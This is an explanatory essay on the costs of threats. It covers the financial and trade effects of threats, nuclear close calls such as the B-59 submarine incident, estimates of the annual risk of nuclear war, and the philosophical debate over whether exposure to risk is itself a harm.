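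Threats also make it more expensive for companies to raise money. Gonçalves and his co-authors found that investors hold less of the shares that do badly when threats rise, and that these shares earn higher returns on average. In 16 developed countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in threats was followed by share returns, above those on safe assets, that were about 26 percentage points higher over the next five years. Investors expect those returns in exchange for bearing the danger, and companies have to provide them, so some projects that would have been worth financing in calmer times no longer are. Threats accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in these five-year returns, so investors evidently respond to many other things.

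In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) study more than 300,000 monthly prices of government bonds from over 90 countries since 1822. Unlike newspaper indices, their study identifies who is threatening whom. Military threats lowered the price of the threatened state's bonds but not of the threatening state's. A government whose bonds fall in price has to pay more to borrow, so even before a threat is carried out, it imposes the kind of unequal cost that helps a coercer in Nash's model.

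Wars on a country's own territory did much more damage, causing sharp losses for bondholders and raising the risk of default. Lenders can also lose a good deal when a government fights mainly abroad. Columbia Business School describes research on three centuries of American and British debt, which found that investors lost about 14 percent in real terms over the first four years of a war.

### Tariffs that may or may not come

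Trade policy provides an unusually clean test because a government can remove a threat without changing the rest of the policy. In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, Pierce and Schott (2016) studied American tariffs on Chinese goods, which averaged about 4 percent during the 1990s. The president had to renew these low rates every year, and Congress could overrule him. If the rates had lapsed, the average tariff would have risen to about 37 percent. The House of Representatives voted three times in the early 1990s to let them lapse, but they never did.

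In 2000 Congress agreed to make the low rates permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization, which it did at the end of 2001. The tariffs American importers paid didn't change, but imports from China grew most in the industries where tariffs would have risen furthest, and more American firms began importing. Those industries also lost more American factory jobs. Pierce and Schott found no similar pattern in the European Union, where policy hadn't changed.

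The threat had therefore held back trade for years, even though nobody carried it out. Like the firm with the factory, companies had been reluctant to pay for supply chains that one vote in Congress could ruin. This caution hurt exporters in China and buyers in the United States, but it let some American workers keep jobs that they lost once the threat was gone. Other threats also benefit some people. When the American stock market reopened after the September 2001 attacks, transport shares fell 13 percent and precious-metals shares rose 7.4 percent, according to Caldara and Iacoviello. An estimate of the harm a threat does to a whole economy has to subtract such gains.

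Congress used the annual votes partly to press Beijing on human rights, so the threat was coercive toward China. For American importers it was a hazard, because no one was demanding anything of them.

Tariff threats became much more common in 2025. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) had AI language models read companies' conference calls with investors and financial analysts' reports, and record which governments were using economic pressure and how firms responded. More than 60 percent of firms said in 2025 that tariffs affected them. American companies reported plans to bring production home, or to buy from Mexico and Vietnam instead of China. Chinese technology firms under American export controls reported spending more on research to replace products they could no longer buy. The research costs them money now, but if it succeeds, the next threat to cut them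 off will have a smaller *D* and extract less.

Iacoviello (2026), in *Discussion of "Geoeconomic Pressure"*, found that changes between 2024 and 2025 in how firms talked about tariffs were correlated with changes in how much they invested. The precautions seem to be real, but it is unclear how many were responses to threats rather than to tariffs already in force. Clayton and colleagues stated in an early summary that firms respond differently to a policy in force and to one that may come, but their main results on the 2025 American tariffs combine the two, as does Iacoviello's comparison.

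Successful threats are especially easy to miss. Columbia Business School notes that many threats are never carried out because the target complies. In early 2025 the United States threatened Colombia with tariffs to make it accept military flights carrying deported migrants. Colombia complied within a day, so the threatened tariffs do not appear in the trade figures.

### Saving under the bomb

Fear of nuclear war may lead people to save less, though the effect would be very hard to see in any one household. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod compared the American private saving rate with the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets closer to midnight when it believes the world is closer to catastrophe. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight. He later found that countries where more people expected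 a world war also had lower saving rates. In 1993 he and the political scientist Bruce Russett reported that Americans who had become less worried about nuclear war as the Cold War ended were also more inclined to save.

The three results point in the same direction, but none is strong evidence. The Bulletin has moved the clock only every few years, and saving also depends on taxes, pensions, inflation and share prices, which changed a great deal over the same period. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, with few countries to compare. The survey is better because it covers individuals, though people who feel optimistic about peace may also be optimistic or careful in other ways.

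If nuclear fear did reduce saving, the people who saved less bore the loss twenty or thirty years later, when they were still alive and had less to retire on. They presumably enjoyed spending the money, and they would have been right not to save if the bombs had fallen.

### Deaths on the road

Avoiding one danger can expose people to a worse one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) that many Americans drove in the last three months of 2001 because they were afraid to fly. By comparing fatal crashes with those in earlier years, he estimated that about 350 additional people died on the roads, more than died aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he estimated about 1,500 additional road deaths in the twelve months after the attacks.

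These numbers depend on what would have happened without the attacks, which nobody can observe. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su et al., 2009) found that the increase in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast and attributed it to stressed and impaired driving instead of to people avoiding planes. The attacks would have caused the deaths under either explanation, but only under Gigerenzer's would the deaths have resulted from people taking precautions.

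If he is right, the precaution of driving instead of flying made death more likely for most travellers, because driving a long distance is far more dangerous than flying, and so *p* − *q* was negative. The attackers had killed nearly 3,000 people, and travellers needed no further announcement to believe that it might happen again.

### The cost of arms

The most expensive precaution of the nuclear age is probably the weapons themselves. *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent about 5.5 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected spending of 946 billion dollars from 2025 to 2034.

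Governments generally spend more on their armed forces when danger rises. In Caldara and Iacoviello's data for 26 countries, military spending rose by an average of about 2 percent of GDP after a one-standard-deviation rise in news coverage of danger involving a country. The typical increase was closer to 0.6 percent, but a few countries that armed on a huge scale raised the average. Some of those countries were already at war, so not all of the spending was precautionary.

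A passer-by who takes taxis for safety doesn't endanger anyone else in particular, but a government that buys a missile for its own protection creates a new threat to its rival, which may respond by buying missiles too. Both governments can end up spending more without being any safer. This can happen even if neither is acting foolishly, since disarming alone might leave either one worse off.

### How much of this is the threatener's doing?

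None of these precautions would have been necessary without the threat, but blaming the threatener for all of them would make him responsible for other people's misjudgments of the danger. A useful test is whether a precaution was sensible given what the person taking it had reason to believe. By this test, the robber with the toy gun is responsible for the taxis, because he made his victim believe she was in danger. The importers who stayed away from China in the 1990s also acted sensibly.

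The road deaths are different, because travellers could have known that driving was more dangerous. Al-Qaeda still contributed to these deaths, and terrorists generally hope that people will overreact. But alarming news coverage and the travellers' own misjudgements also contributed, and better information might have saved some travellers without making another attack any less likely.

It is harder to say whether the economy as a whole overreacts. Coverage of geopolitical danger jumped to a permanently higher level after September 2001, and Caldara and Iacoviello leave open whether the danger had grown or only the perception of it. Gonçalves and colleagues tested for overreaction among investors. If frightened investors push share prices down too far when threats rise, calmer professionals should think shares are underpriced. But in surveys, more fund managers say shares are overpriced when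 threats rise. Rises in threats were also followed by large falls in consumption over the long term, so investors had a real danger to respond to. The survey evidence is suggestive at best, since fund managers read the same news as everyone else and may make the same mistakes.

For nuclear arms, it isn't clear which costs to count as precautions. The 5.5 trillion dollars paid both for protection against Soviet threats and for the ability to make American ones. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of a missile force he did not have, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. He wanted them to believe him, so he shares the blame for what they spent as a result. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown American officials that he had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman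 missiles, and his bluff can't explain much of that.

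## The chance that the threat is carried out

When the United States deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, it took on a small daily risk of firing them, whatever its presidents intended. This risk is harder to measure than a threat's other harms, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes several ways a nuclear war can begin. Leaders may attack deliberately. A weapon may explode, or a crew may launch one, without the leaders' orders. Or leaders may launch what they believe is a counterattack when the other side hasn't fired, which the paper calls inadvertent war.

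Making a threat believable also makes accidents and mistakes more likely. A higher alert makes more weapons ready to use within minutes. If officers may fire without contacting headquarters, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by cutting communications, but the decision to fire passes to people who know less than their leaders. An opponent who takes the threat seriously is also more likely to interpret a strange signal as an attack.

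### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to protect the island from an American invasion. Kennedy responded with a blockade and put American strategic forces on DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for general war. The Soviet Union also raised its alert level, though not as far. Burr and Kimball (2022) conclude in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that neither leader wanted war, and that both settled partly because they feared an accident or miscalculation.

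Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the American navy didn't know about the torpedoes. Its ships used practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes extreme heat and failing equipment on board the submarines.

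One of the submarines, B-59, ran down its batteries and surfaced on the night of 27 October. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard and later recalled aircraft passing 20 or 30 metres overhead, searchlights, and more than 300 shells fired from automatic cannon. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly thought that war had started. According to other submariners, he ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

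The National Security Archive (2022) notes that the captain was authorised to use his weapons in war. So whether the Soviet Union used a nuclear weapon that night may have depended on whether the captain, blinded by searchlights, believed war had begun.

We can't be sure how close Savitsky came to using the torpedo. In his only known public account, given in 1997, Arkhipov said the captain *could* have ordered a dive and an attack, and didn't mention his own part in stopping him. The men who reported the order weren't on the conning tower, and one of them, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. There is better evidence for the misreading than for the order. Even if Savitsky had sunk an American ship with the torpedo, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have stopped short of full-scale war.

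Estimates of the overall danger differ widely. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports that Kennedy put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, 26 years later, put it at no more than 1 in 100. Neither knew about the incident on B-59 when he made his estimate. Martin Hellman (2022), a Stanford engineer, thinks a crisis like that of 1962 has a more than 10 percent chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war.

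The 1 percent risk Bundy estimated is still high for a crisis that lasted thirteen days. A steady risk of 0.1 percent a year would take ten years to add up to as much.

### A training tape and a false alarm

On 9 November 1979 an operator at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, mistakenly fed a tape of a simulated nuclear attack into the warning system. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) mentions the incident and reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984.

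Most of these alarms did not get past the first stage of review. Barrett and colleagues describe a procedure in which a first signal leads to an initial conference, where operators look for a fault. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, a threat assessment follows, and only a high-confidence assessment leads to a briefing for the president. Their yearly figures for 1977 to 1983 total 999 initial conferences but only six threat assessments.

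The president's time to decide depends on where the missiles seem to be coming from. A missile from another continent may leave up to half an hour. One from a submarine near the coast may leave effectively no time between confirmation of the attack and the deadline for ordering a coordinated response.

In a crisis, governments have a reason to act on less evidence. Barrett and colleagues assume that Washington and Moscow normally wait for both satellites and radar to indicate an attack, but would accept a warning from either one in a crisis to save time. Each false alarm is then more dangerous, even though the equipment doesn't produce them more often.

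Under the model's assumptions, the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis, yet those hours account for roughly half the risk of inadvertent war. The risk per hour is therefore several hundred times higher during a crisis than at other times. This estimate is not based on observation, but it gives some idea of how much a confrontation can add to the ordinary risk of having missiles ready to fire.

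### How small risks add up

If the chance of nuclear war is *r* each year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war compounds to about 55 percent over 80 years, and a 0.1 percent annual risk to about 8 percent. Hellman points out that at 1 percent a year, a nuclear war would be more likely than not within the expected 85-year lifetime of a child born today.

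The 81 years since Nagasaki are less reassuring than they seem. To find the highest annual risk that is compatible with them at the 95 percent level, we look for the risk at which so long a quiet period would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *r*)⁸¹ = 0.05

This gives an *r* of about 3.6 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but it doesn't rule out 2 or 3 percent. It also does little to distinguish between lower figures. The chance of 81 quiet years is 92 percent if the annual risk is 0.1 percent, and 44 percent if it is 1 percent, so getting through them should only about double the odds we give the lower figure over the higher one. The same difficulty applies to any technology with a short record and no disaster, including AI.

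The formula uses the same risk for every year, although 1962 was clearly more dangerous than most. This makes little difference when the risks are small, because a few bad weeks and many quiet years then produce nearly the same total risk as a constant risk with the same average.

### Estimates of the annual risk

Since the record leaves so much open, analysts have tried to estimate the risk in other ways. Hellman's *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) breaks the path to nuclear use into steps. He counts three events in about fifty years that could have started a crisis over Cuba, or 6 percent a year. He estimates that one in three such events leads to a major crisis, and that a major crisis has a 10 to 50 percent chance of ending in nuclear use. Multiplying the three numbers gives a risk of 0.2 to 1 percent a year. The result depends heavily on the last number, which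 is largely a judgment about a single crisis.

Barrett and colleagues combined false-alarm data with estimates of how often crises occur and how leaders would respond. Their median estimate of the chance of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. They had to estimate how likely a leader is to launch on a false alarm, which has never happened. They started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then lowered the estimate for each alarm that passed without a launch. After ten such alarms, this method still gives an average chance of 1 in 12 that the next one ends in a launch. With so few cases, much of the answer comes from the starting assumption. They advise giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

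In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The paper also summarises earlier surveys, including one for Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 and a 2022 forecasting tournament. In its *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* project, the forecasting platform Metaculus estimated the risk of full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 and considered an accident or false alarm the most likely route to escalation.

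| Estimate | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 79 experts | Nuclear attack anywhere | 2.2% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% |
| Hellman | Nuclear use after a crisis like Cuba | 0.2–1% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.26% |
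| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament, 12 experts | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.11–0.12% |
| 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.05–0.06% |

The two annual figures for the 2024 survey assume a constant risk over twenty years.

The estimates differ partly because they concern different events. A terrorist bomb would count in the Lugar survey but not in an estimate of full-scale war. But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. Scouras notes that answers to the Lugar survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the highest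 estimate was about four million times the lowest.

Better records of past incidents would make the risk easier to estimate, but governments keep many of these records secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a fuller list of close calls could help establish a minimum level of risk, though not a precise figure. Even with a complete list, people could disagree about the risk, because an incident like the one on B-59 is evidence both that people misread signals and that someone can catch the error in time.

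### Expected deaths

Climate scientists have modelled a war in which 4,400 warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and several allied countries. About 360 million people die in the explosions. Soot from the fires then blocks sunlight, and harvests collapse. With international trade stopped, more than 5 billion people could starve by the end of the second year.

If such a war has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected toll is

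0.001 × 5,000,000,000 = 5,000,000 deaths a year

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 105,000 people, and perhaps twice as many counting later deaths from burns and radiation. On these figures, the expected deaths from each year of living with the risk are at least twenty times the number the two bombings caused.

The famine is the least certain part of the calculation. The models don't allow for farmers switching crops or people eating unusual foods. Scouras also reports disputes over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere and suspicions that some researchers have an antinuclear bias. The US Defense Department leaves nuclear winter out of its planning. Even if we count only the 360 million people killed by the explosions, an annual risk of 0.1 percent means 360,000 expected deaths a year.

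The probability is a bigger problem because it must be for a war that large, and most published estimates concern smaller events. The 2022 tournament comes closest, with a threshold of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 percent a year therefore implies at least 400,000 expected deaths annually. The 2024 survey implies a much lower minimum, between 5,000 and 26,000 a year, because its threshold is only 10 million deaths.

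It is therefore plausible, though not proven, that a year of nuclear danger is worse in expectation than the only nuclear attacks that have taken place. An expected toll of 5 million deaths doesn't mean that millions of people died last year, and philosophers disagree about whether people who come through such a risk unhurt have been harmed at all. Threatening a nuclear war also does far less expected damage than fighting one, since 5 million is a thousandth of the 5 billion deaths expected from the war itself.

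Most of the 5 million expected deaths can't be attributed to any particular threat, since the missiles would be a hazard without one. But a threat could still add greatly to the risk. If a confrontation today carried even a 1 percent chance of the war that kills 5 billion people, it would add 50 million expected deaths within weeks.

### The wars that deterrence may have prevented

Defenders of nuclear weapons reply that this calculation leaves out the lives these weapons have saved. The major powers have not fought a full-scale war with each other since 1945, and fear of nuclear war may be the reason. If so, the net harm of the nuclear danger is the expected deaths from nuclear war minus the expected deaths in the wars that this fear prevented.

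Fear of nuclear attack makes an unfamiliar radar signal dangerous, but it also gives leaders a reason not to invade one another. A calculation that counted only the danger would be biased, though the deterrent effect is at least as hard to measure.

Supporters often cite a graph in the US government's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, which shows wartime deaths since 1600 and a sharp fall after 1945. Scouras reports that he and his colleagues could not reproduce the graph, which combined incompatible databases and grouped the years into periods of unequal length. When they recalculated the figures year by year, death rates since the Second World War were similar to those in many earlier periods. Quiet periods have also usually followed major wars, with or without nuclear weapons.

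*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests whether the long peace is unusual, using wars from 1823 to 2003. Simulations in which the underlying risk of war never changed usually produced a peace at least as long. Nuclear deterrence may still have worked, but there have been too few large wars to show it. The same model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War, or about one such war every 161 years.

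This allows a rough estimate of how many lives deterrence might save. The Second World War killed about 80 million people. One such war every 161 years amounts to about 500,000 deaths a year. If nuclear weapons prevented all of these wars, they would prevent more deaths than they caused, on average, as long as the annual chance of a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people was below 0.01 percent. For a nuclear war that killed 360 million, the threshold is about 0.14 percent.

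Published estimates for large nuclear wars are mostly above the first threshold but fall on both sides of the second. So even if we generously assume that nuclear weapons prevented every war of this kind, the answer depends on whether the soot causes a global famine. Without that assumption, the case for a net benefit is weaker, since trade, alliances and memories of the last war may also have kept the peace. But wars between industrial powers without nuclear weapons might have become deadlier than the Second World War, which would strengthen the case.

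The likelihood of a nuclear war and its deadliness also affect each other. Smaller arsenals would make a war less deadly, but Scouras warns that they might make it more likely by giving leaders less to fear. The Defense Department has similarly argued that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthens deterrence.

Deterrence may have prevented large wars, but it doesn't follow that every nuclear threat helped. The United States and the Soviet Union already deterred each other in October 1969. Near the end of Nixon's secret alert that month, American crews flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a stretch. The flights added some chance of an accident, and there is no sign that they prevented a war.

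## Whether being exposed to a risk is itself a harm

Nixon kept the alert secret, so few of the Alaskans beneath those bombers can have known about the flights, and no bomb fell. Did the flights harm them anyway? Philosophers usually approach the question through smaller cases. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines that Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Adam is not injured or frightened, and the near miss doesn't lead him to take taxis instead of walking.

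Most people who write about such cases think Beth wronged Adam, but they disagree about whether she also harmed him. Some deny both. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, reports the legal theorist Heidi Hurd's argument that a risk of a wrong can't itself be a wrong, because the definition would be circular. Placani answers that the definition isn't circular if we distinguish the wrong of endangering someone from the wrong that may follow. If risk is a harm, it can also harm people whom nobody has wronged. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, describes a woman with a heart condition that severe stress could make fatal. She never experiences such stress or learns of the condition, but he thinks the risk could still have harmed her.

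In this debate, a pure risk is usually one that doesn't lead to the feared outcome *and* that the person at risk doesn't know about. This definition excludes the effects of fear and precautions. It also excludes the target of a coercive threat, who has to know about the threat for it to make her do anything. But we can still ask whether the danger itself adds to what she loses through her concession, fear and precautions. A nuclear threat also endangers many people who don't know about it, including babies.

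Counting risk as a harm would help explain some common judgments about risky acts. In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, and the gun doesn't fire. Most of us think that the law may forbid this, that the sleeper has a strong right against it, and that a bystander may use force to stop it. Many theories hold that the law may restrict people to prevent harm, that a right is stronger the worse the harm it guards against, and that defensive force must be in proportion to the harm averted. Courts, too, often award compensation only for harm. If the sleeper suffered no harm, our three judgments about the case need another explanation.

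### Unwanted risk as a frustrated preference

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they don't want, and that anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest and leaves the victim worse off. As Rowe explains the reasoning, we would all prefer not to face a chance of harm, and it is bad for us when our preferences are not met. Our preferences can go unmet without our knowing, so the argument applies to Adam.

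The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objected that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. If harm depends on preferences, a daredevil who would have enjoyed the near miss loses nothing by it. Bowen also criticizes the preference view, but he doesn't think this objection counts against it, because anyone who measures welfare by preferences already accepts that the same event can harm one person and not another.

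Another objection is that people sometimes want what is bad for them, such as a slice of cherry pie when they don't know they have developed an allergy to it. We might therefore count only the preferences people would have if they knew all the facts, but then Adam would know that the car was going to miss him and would have no reason to mind. Bowen thinks a defender of the view can answer this objection too, by distinguishing between knowing the odds beforehand and knowing the result. Someone who knows that the allergy flares up half the time, but not whether it will flare up today, still faces a risk.

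Bowen's own objection is harder to answer. Suppose Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never gets there. The snow does him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing. Likewise, most of us want to avoid risk only because we don't want to get hurt. If Adam gets home unhurt, he has what he wanted.

To test this, Bowen imagines someone who would receive full compensation for an injury, including for any anxiety, so that she doesn't mind whether it happens. We would find it odd if she still minded the *risk* of the injury. Some people may dislike risk for its own sake, and exposing them to it would then harm them. But it would be strange if playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person mattered only when that person had this unusual preference.

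In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) defends the preference-based view against several objections, including the claim that risk-harm doesn't exist. He describes the view as widely unpopular. He argues that people who face unwanted risks *can* suffer harm. If only people who dislike risk for its own sake are harmed in this way, his argument doesn't explain why it is wrong to endanger everyone else.

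A person may well want, for its own sake, not to have her life depend on a stranger's whim, and that preference isn't odd. But it concerns who controls the danger rather than how large the danger is, so a robber with a gun frustrates it while a rotten bridge doesn't.

### Options closed off

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in it, the trap takes away the option of walking there safely. He holds that people need a good range of acceptable options to direct their own lives, so taking away safe options can harm them even if they never notice. In his example, a bullet just misses a woman's head. One step to the left would have killed her, so for that moment she was less free to move than she thought.

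This fits a threat better than it fits drunk driving. The robber takes away the option of walking home safely with the wallet, which the passer-by was about to use. Beth takes away only Adam's option of stepping safely into the road, which he wasn't going to use, and only for a second or two. Oberdiek writes that a risk in effect attaches sanctions to certain options, which is what a coercive threat does.

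Oberdiek's account has trouble with victims who aren't choosing anything. Bowen points out that the sleeping housemate isn't considering any options while the gun is at her head. The shooter risks ending all her future choices, but if the gun doesn't fire, she still has all of them. A baby or a person with late-stage Alzheimer's disease can't lose the kind of autonomy Oberdiek has in mind, yet it is clearly as bad to play Russian roulette on them as on anyone else.

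Placani adds that the account misses what is so bad about the worst cases. Someone who survived an attempted murder would complain that someone had tried to kill her, not that she had been unable to step to the left.

### Being made a target

Placani's own proposal is based on that complaint. Someone who endangers another person in order to hurt her, without her consent, treats her as if she didn't matter. Placani argues that people have an interest in dignity, meaning in having others recognise their equal moral worth, and that an attack sets back this interest before anyone knows whether the attack will succeed.

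She holds that this is so even if the bullet is certain to miss. But then the harm seems to come entirely from the insult rather than from the probability of being shot. Rowe illustrates this objection with a case in which Beth, meaning to kill Adam, loads a six-shooter with what she believes is a single live round and pulls the trigger. The round is a blank. Adam was never in danger, but Beth showed him as much contempt as if he had been. If contempt harms people, the robber with the toy gun harms his victim too, and neither case shows that *risk* is a harm.

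Bowen thinks Placani has the explanation backwards. Endangering people is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to, so the disrespect can't be the reason we owe it to them. Placani's account also implies that a risk from a falling tree harms someone only if a person caused it, whereas the tree would hurt just as much if the wind blew it down.

Placani limits her argument to people who want the harm to happen. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting. He raises the risk on purpose but would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Most coercers resemble Martin. A robber would rather get the wallet without killing anyone, and a government that deliberately raises the risk of war hopes that war won't happen. Placani allows that reckless or negligent risks may also offend against dignity, but she doesn't work out which ones do. So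 her argument applies most clearly to attempted murder, less clearly to nuclear brinkmanship, and hardly at all to a false alarm.

### Can a probability set anything back?

Rowe also argues against risk-harm in general. He and the writers he criticises use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition, that to harm someone is to set back one of her legitimate interests. Rowe doubts that a probability can set back an interest, whether it is understood as somebody's degree of belief or as a fact about the world.

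He uses the blank round to argue that a belief about risk isn't itself a harm. Beth reasonably thought she had a 1 in 6 chance of killing Adam, but that probability existed only in her mind and didn't set back any of Adam's interests.

His example for probability as a fact about the world is a lottery machine with twenty balls. Beth has connected it to a gun that is pointed at Adam and will fire if ball 13 comes up. If the risk harms Adam, it must start to do so while the balls are tumbling, because he isn't yet at risk before Beth switches the machine on, and the matter is settled by the time the ball drops.

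Suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows every cause at work, foresees that some other ball will come up. Someone who looked after Adam's interests and knew of this prediction wouldn't pay anything to have the machine stopped. If the risk itself were harming him, she should be willing to pay at least a little. A defender of risk-harm might reply that real people can't predict so well, but that would make the harm depend on our ignorance, and so again on our beliefs.

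Stefánsson replies that Rowe is working with the wrong idea of objective probability. Writers on the ethics of risk usually mean a frequency by it. On that view, if 10 percent of people like Beth have heart attacks, her risk is 10 percent. Stefánsson instead means the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have if she were as well informed about the relevant facts as anyone could be. No such reasoner need exist, so the probability isn't in anybody's mind. The facts determine it, much as they determine the temperature. Hot weather can make it unsafe for Beth to run whether or not she has looked at a thermometer, and a risk of heart attack can likewise set back her interest in safety without her knowing.

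This also lets him answer the lottery machine example. If a perfect predictor is possible, the best possible judgment is that ball 13 has no chance of coming up. Adam is then at no risk, so the example shows nothing about risk. If perfect prediction isn't possible, Adam may well be at risk from the moment Beth presses the button, and his guardian would have a reason to pay to stop the machine.

Stefánsson's reply answers the charge that risk is only in the mind, but it has an awkward consequence. In a world where perfect prediction is possible, every harm that did not happen had a probability of zero, so nobody there has ever faced a pure risk. Whether Beth harmed Adam would then depend on how predictable the future is, not on how she drove. The comparison with temperature is also incomplete. Heat harms runners by giving them heatstroke, and it isn't obvious what a runner who gets home healthy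 has lost. She had an interest in safety, but Bowen's question about preferences applies to interests too, since she may want safety only to avoid getting hurt.

It would also be hard to say how large the harm was. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, imagines a country where people walking their dogs cause one serious accident in every million hours. A pit bull owner can learn little from this figure about the risk of his own walk, because his dog, his route and his habits all affect that risk in ways he can't put a number on. Burri is discussing when imposing a risk is permissible, but the same difficulty arises for harm. Adam's risk depends on whether we compare Beth with all drivers, with drunk drivers, or with drunk drivers on that road at that hour.

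### Counting the exposure and the injury

If exposure to a risk is a harm, we have to decide whether it still counts separately when the injury follows. Bowen imagines two people at risk of the same electric shock, which would do each of them 100 units of harm. The first has a 50 percent chance of receiving it and the second 25 percent. If we suppose, for simplicity, that the harm of being at risk equals the expected harm, they suffer 50 and 25 units from the exposure alone. If both then receive the shock and we add the two kinds of harm together, the first has suffered 150 units and the second 125.

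Bowen finds this implausible, since they received the same shock. It seems even stranger if the cause is lightning. We don't think someone struck by lightning on a hilltop is worse off than someone struck in a valley merely because the first was more likely to be hit.

Finkelstein's solution is that the injury absorbs the harm of the exposure, so the exposure counts only if the injury doesn't happen. Both victims of the shock then suffer a total harm of 100. But if they had escaped the shock, one would have suffered a harm of 50 and the other 25, so the same shock makes the first 50 worse off and the second 75.

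| | 50 percent chance of the shock | 25 percent chance of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the shock doesn't come | 50 | 25 |
| Harm if it comes, counting both | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if it comes, with absorption | 100 | 100 |
| What the shock adds, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

Bowen sees no good reason why exposure to a risk should count as a harm only when the injury doesn't happen. A defender of that view could say that we mind risk only because we mind injury, so the risk no longer matters once we are injured. But that would concede Bowen's point that we don't want to avoid risk for its own sake.

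Double counting also distorts estimates that people make in advance. If facing a danger is a harm of *pD* on top of the expected injury, the total becomes 2*pD*. Absorption barely helps. The victim then suffers *pD* if she escapes and *D* if she doesn't, so the expected total is

(1 − *p*)*pD* + *pD* = (2 − *p*)*pD*

When *p* is small, this is still almost double. The earlier figure of 5 million expected deaths per year of nuclear danger would become nearly 10 million, although neither the missiles nor the chance of war had changed.

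Exposures also add up over time. Someone who faces a 10 percent annual chance of losing 100 for eleven years, and never loses it, would still have suffered a harm of 110, more than the loss itself. By the same arithmetic, if each year since Nagasaki did harm equal to 5 million deaths, the 81 years together did harm equal to about 400 million deaths, more than the 360 million people the explosions would kill in the modelled nuclear war.

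This mainly shows that *pD* is far too high a value for the harm of an exposure that came to nothing, rather than that a danger can do as much damage as the disaster. A defender of risk-harm could set the value much lower, and then it would make little difference to the total. Expected deaths are still a good reason to reduce a danger, but they aren't losses that the survivors have already suffered.

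### Wronging people without harming them

None of this excuses Beth. Perry, Rowe and Bowen all allow that imposing a risk can be wrong without being harmful. Feinberg's definition of a wrong, as a violation of someone's rights without justification or excuse, leaves room for this. The wrong can also be greater when the risk is greater. Bowen accepts that the person with a 50 percent chance of the shock has the stronger complaint, as long as we don't say that she suffered more.

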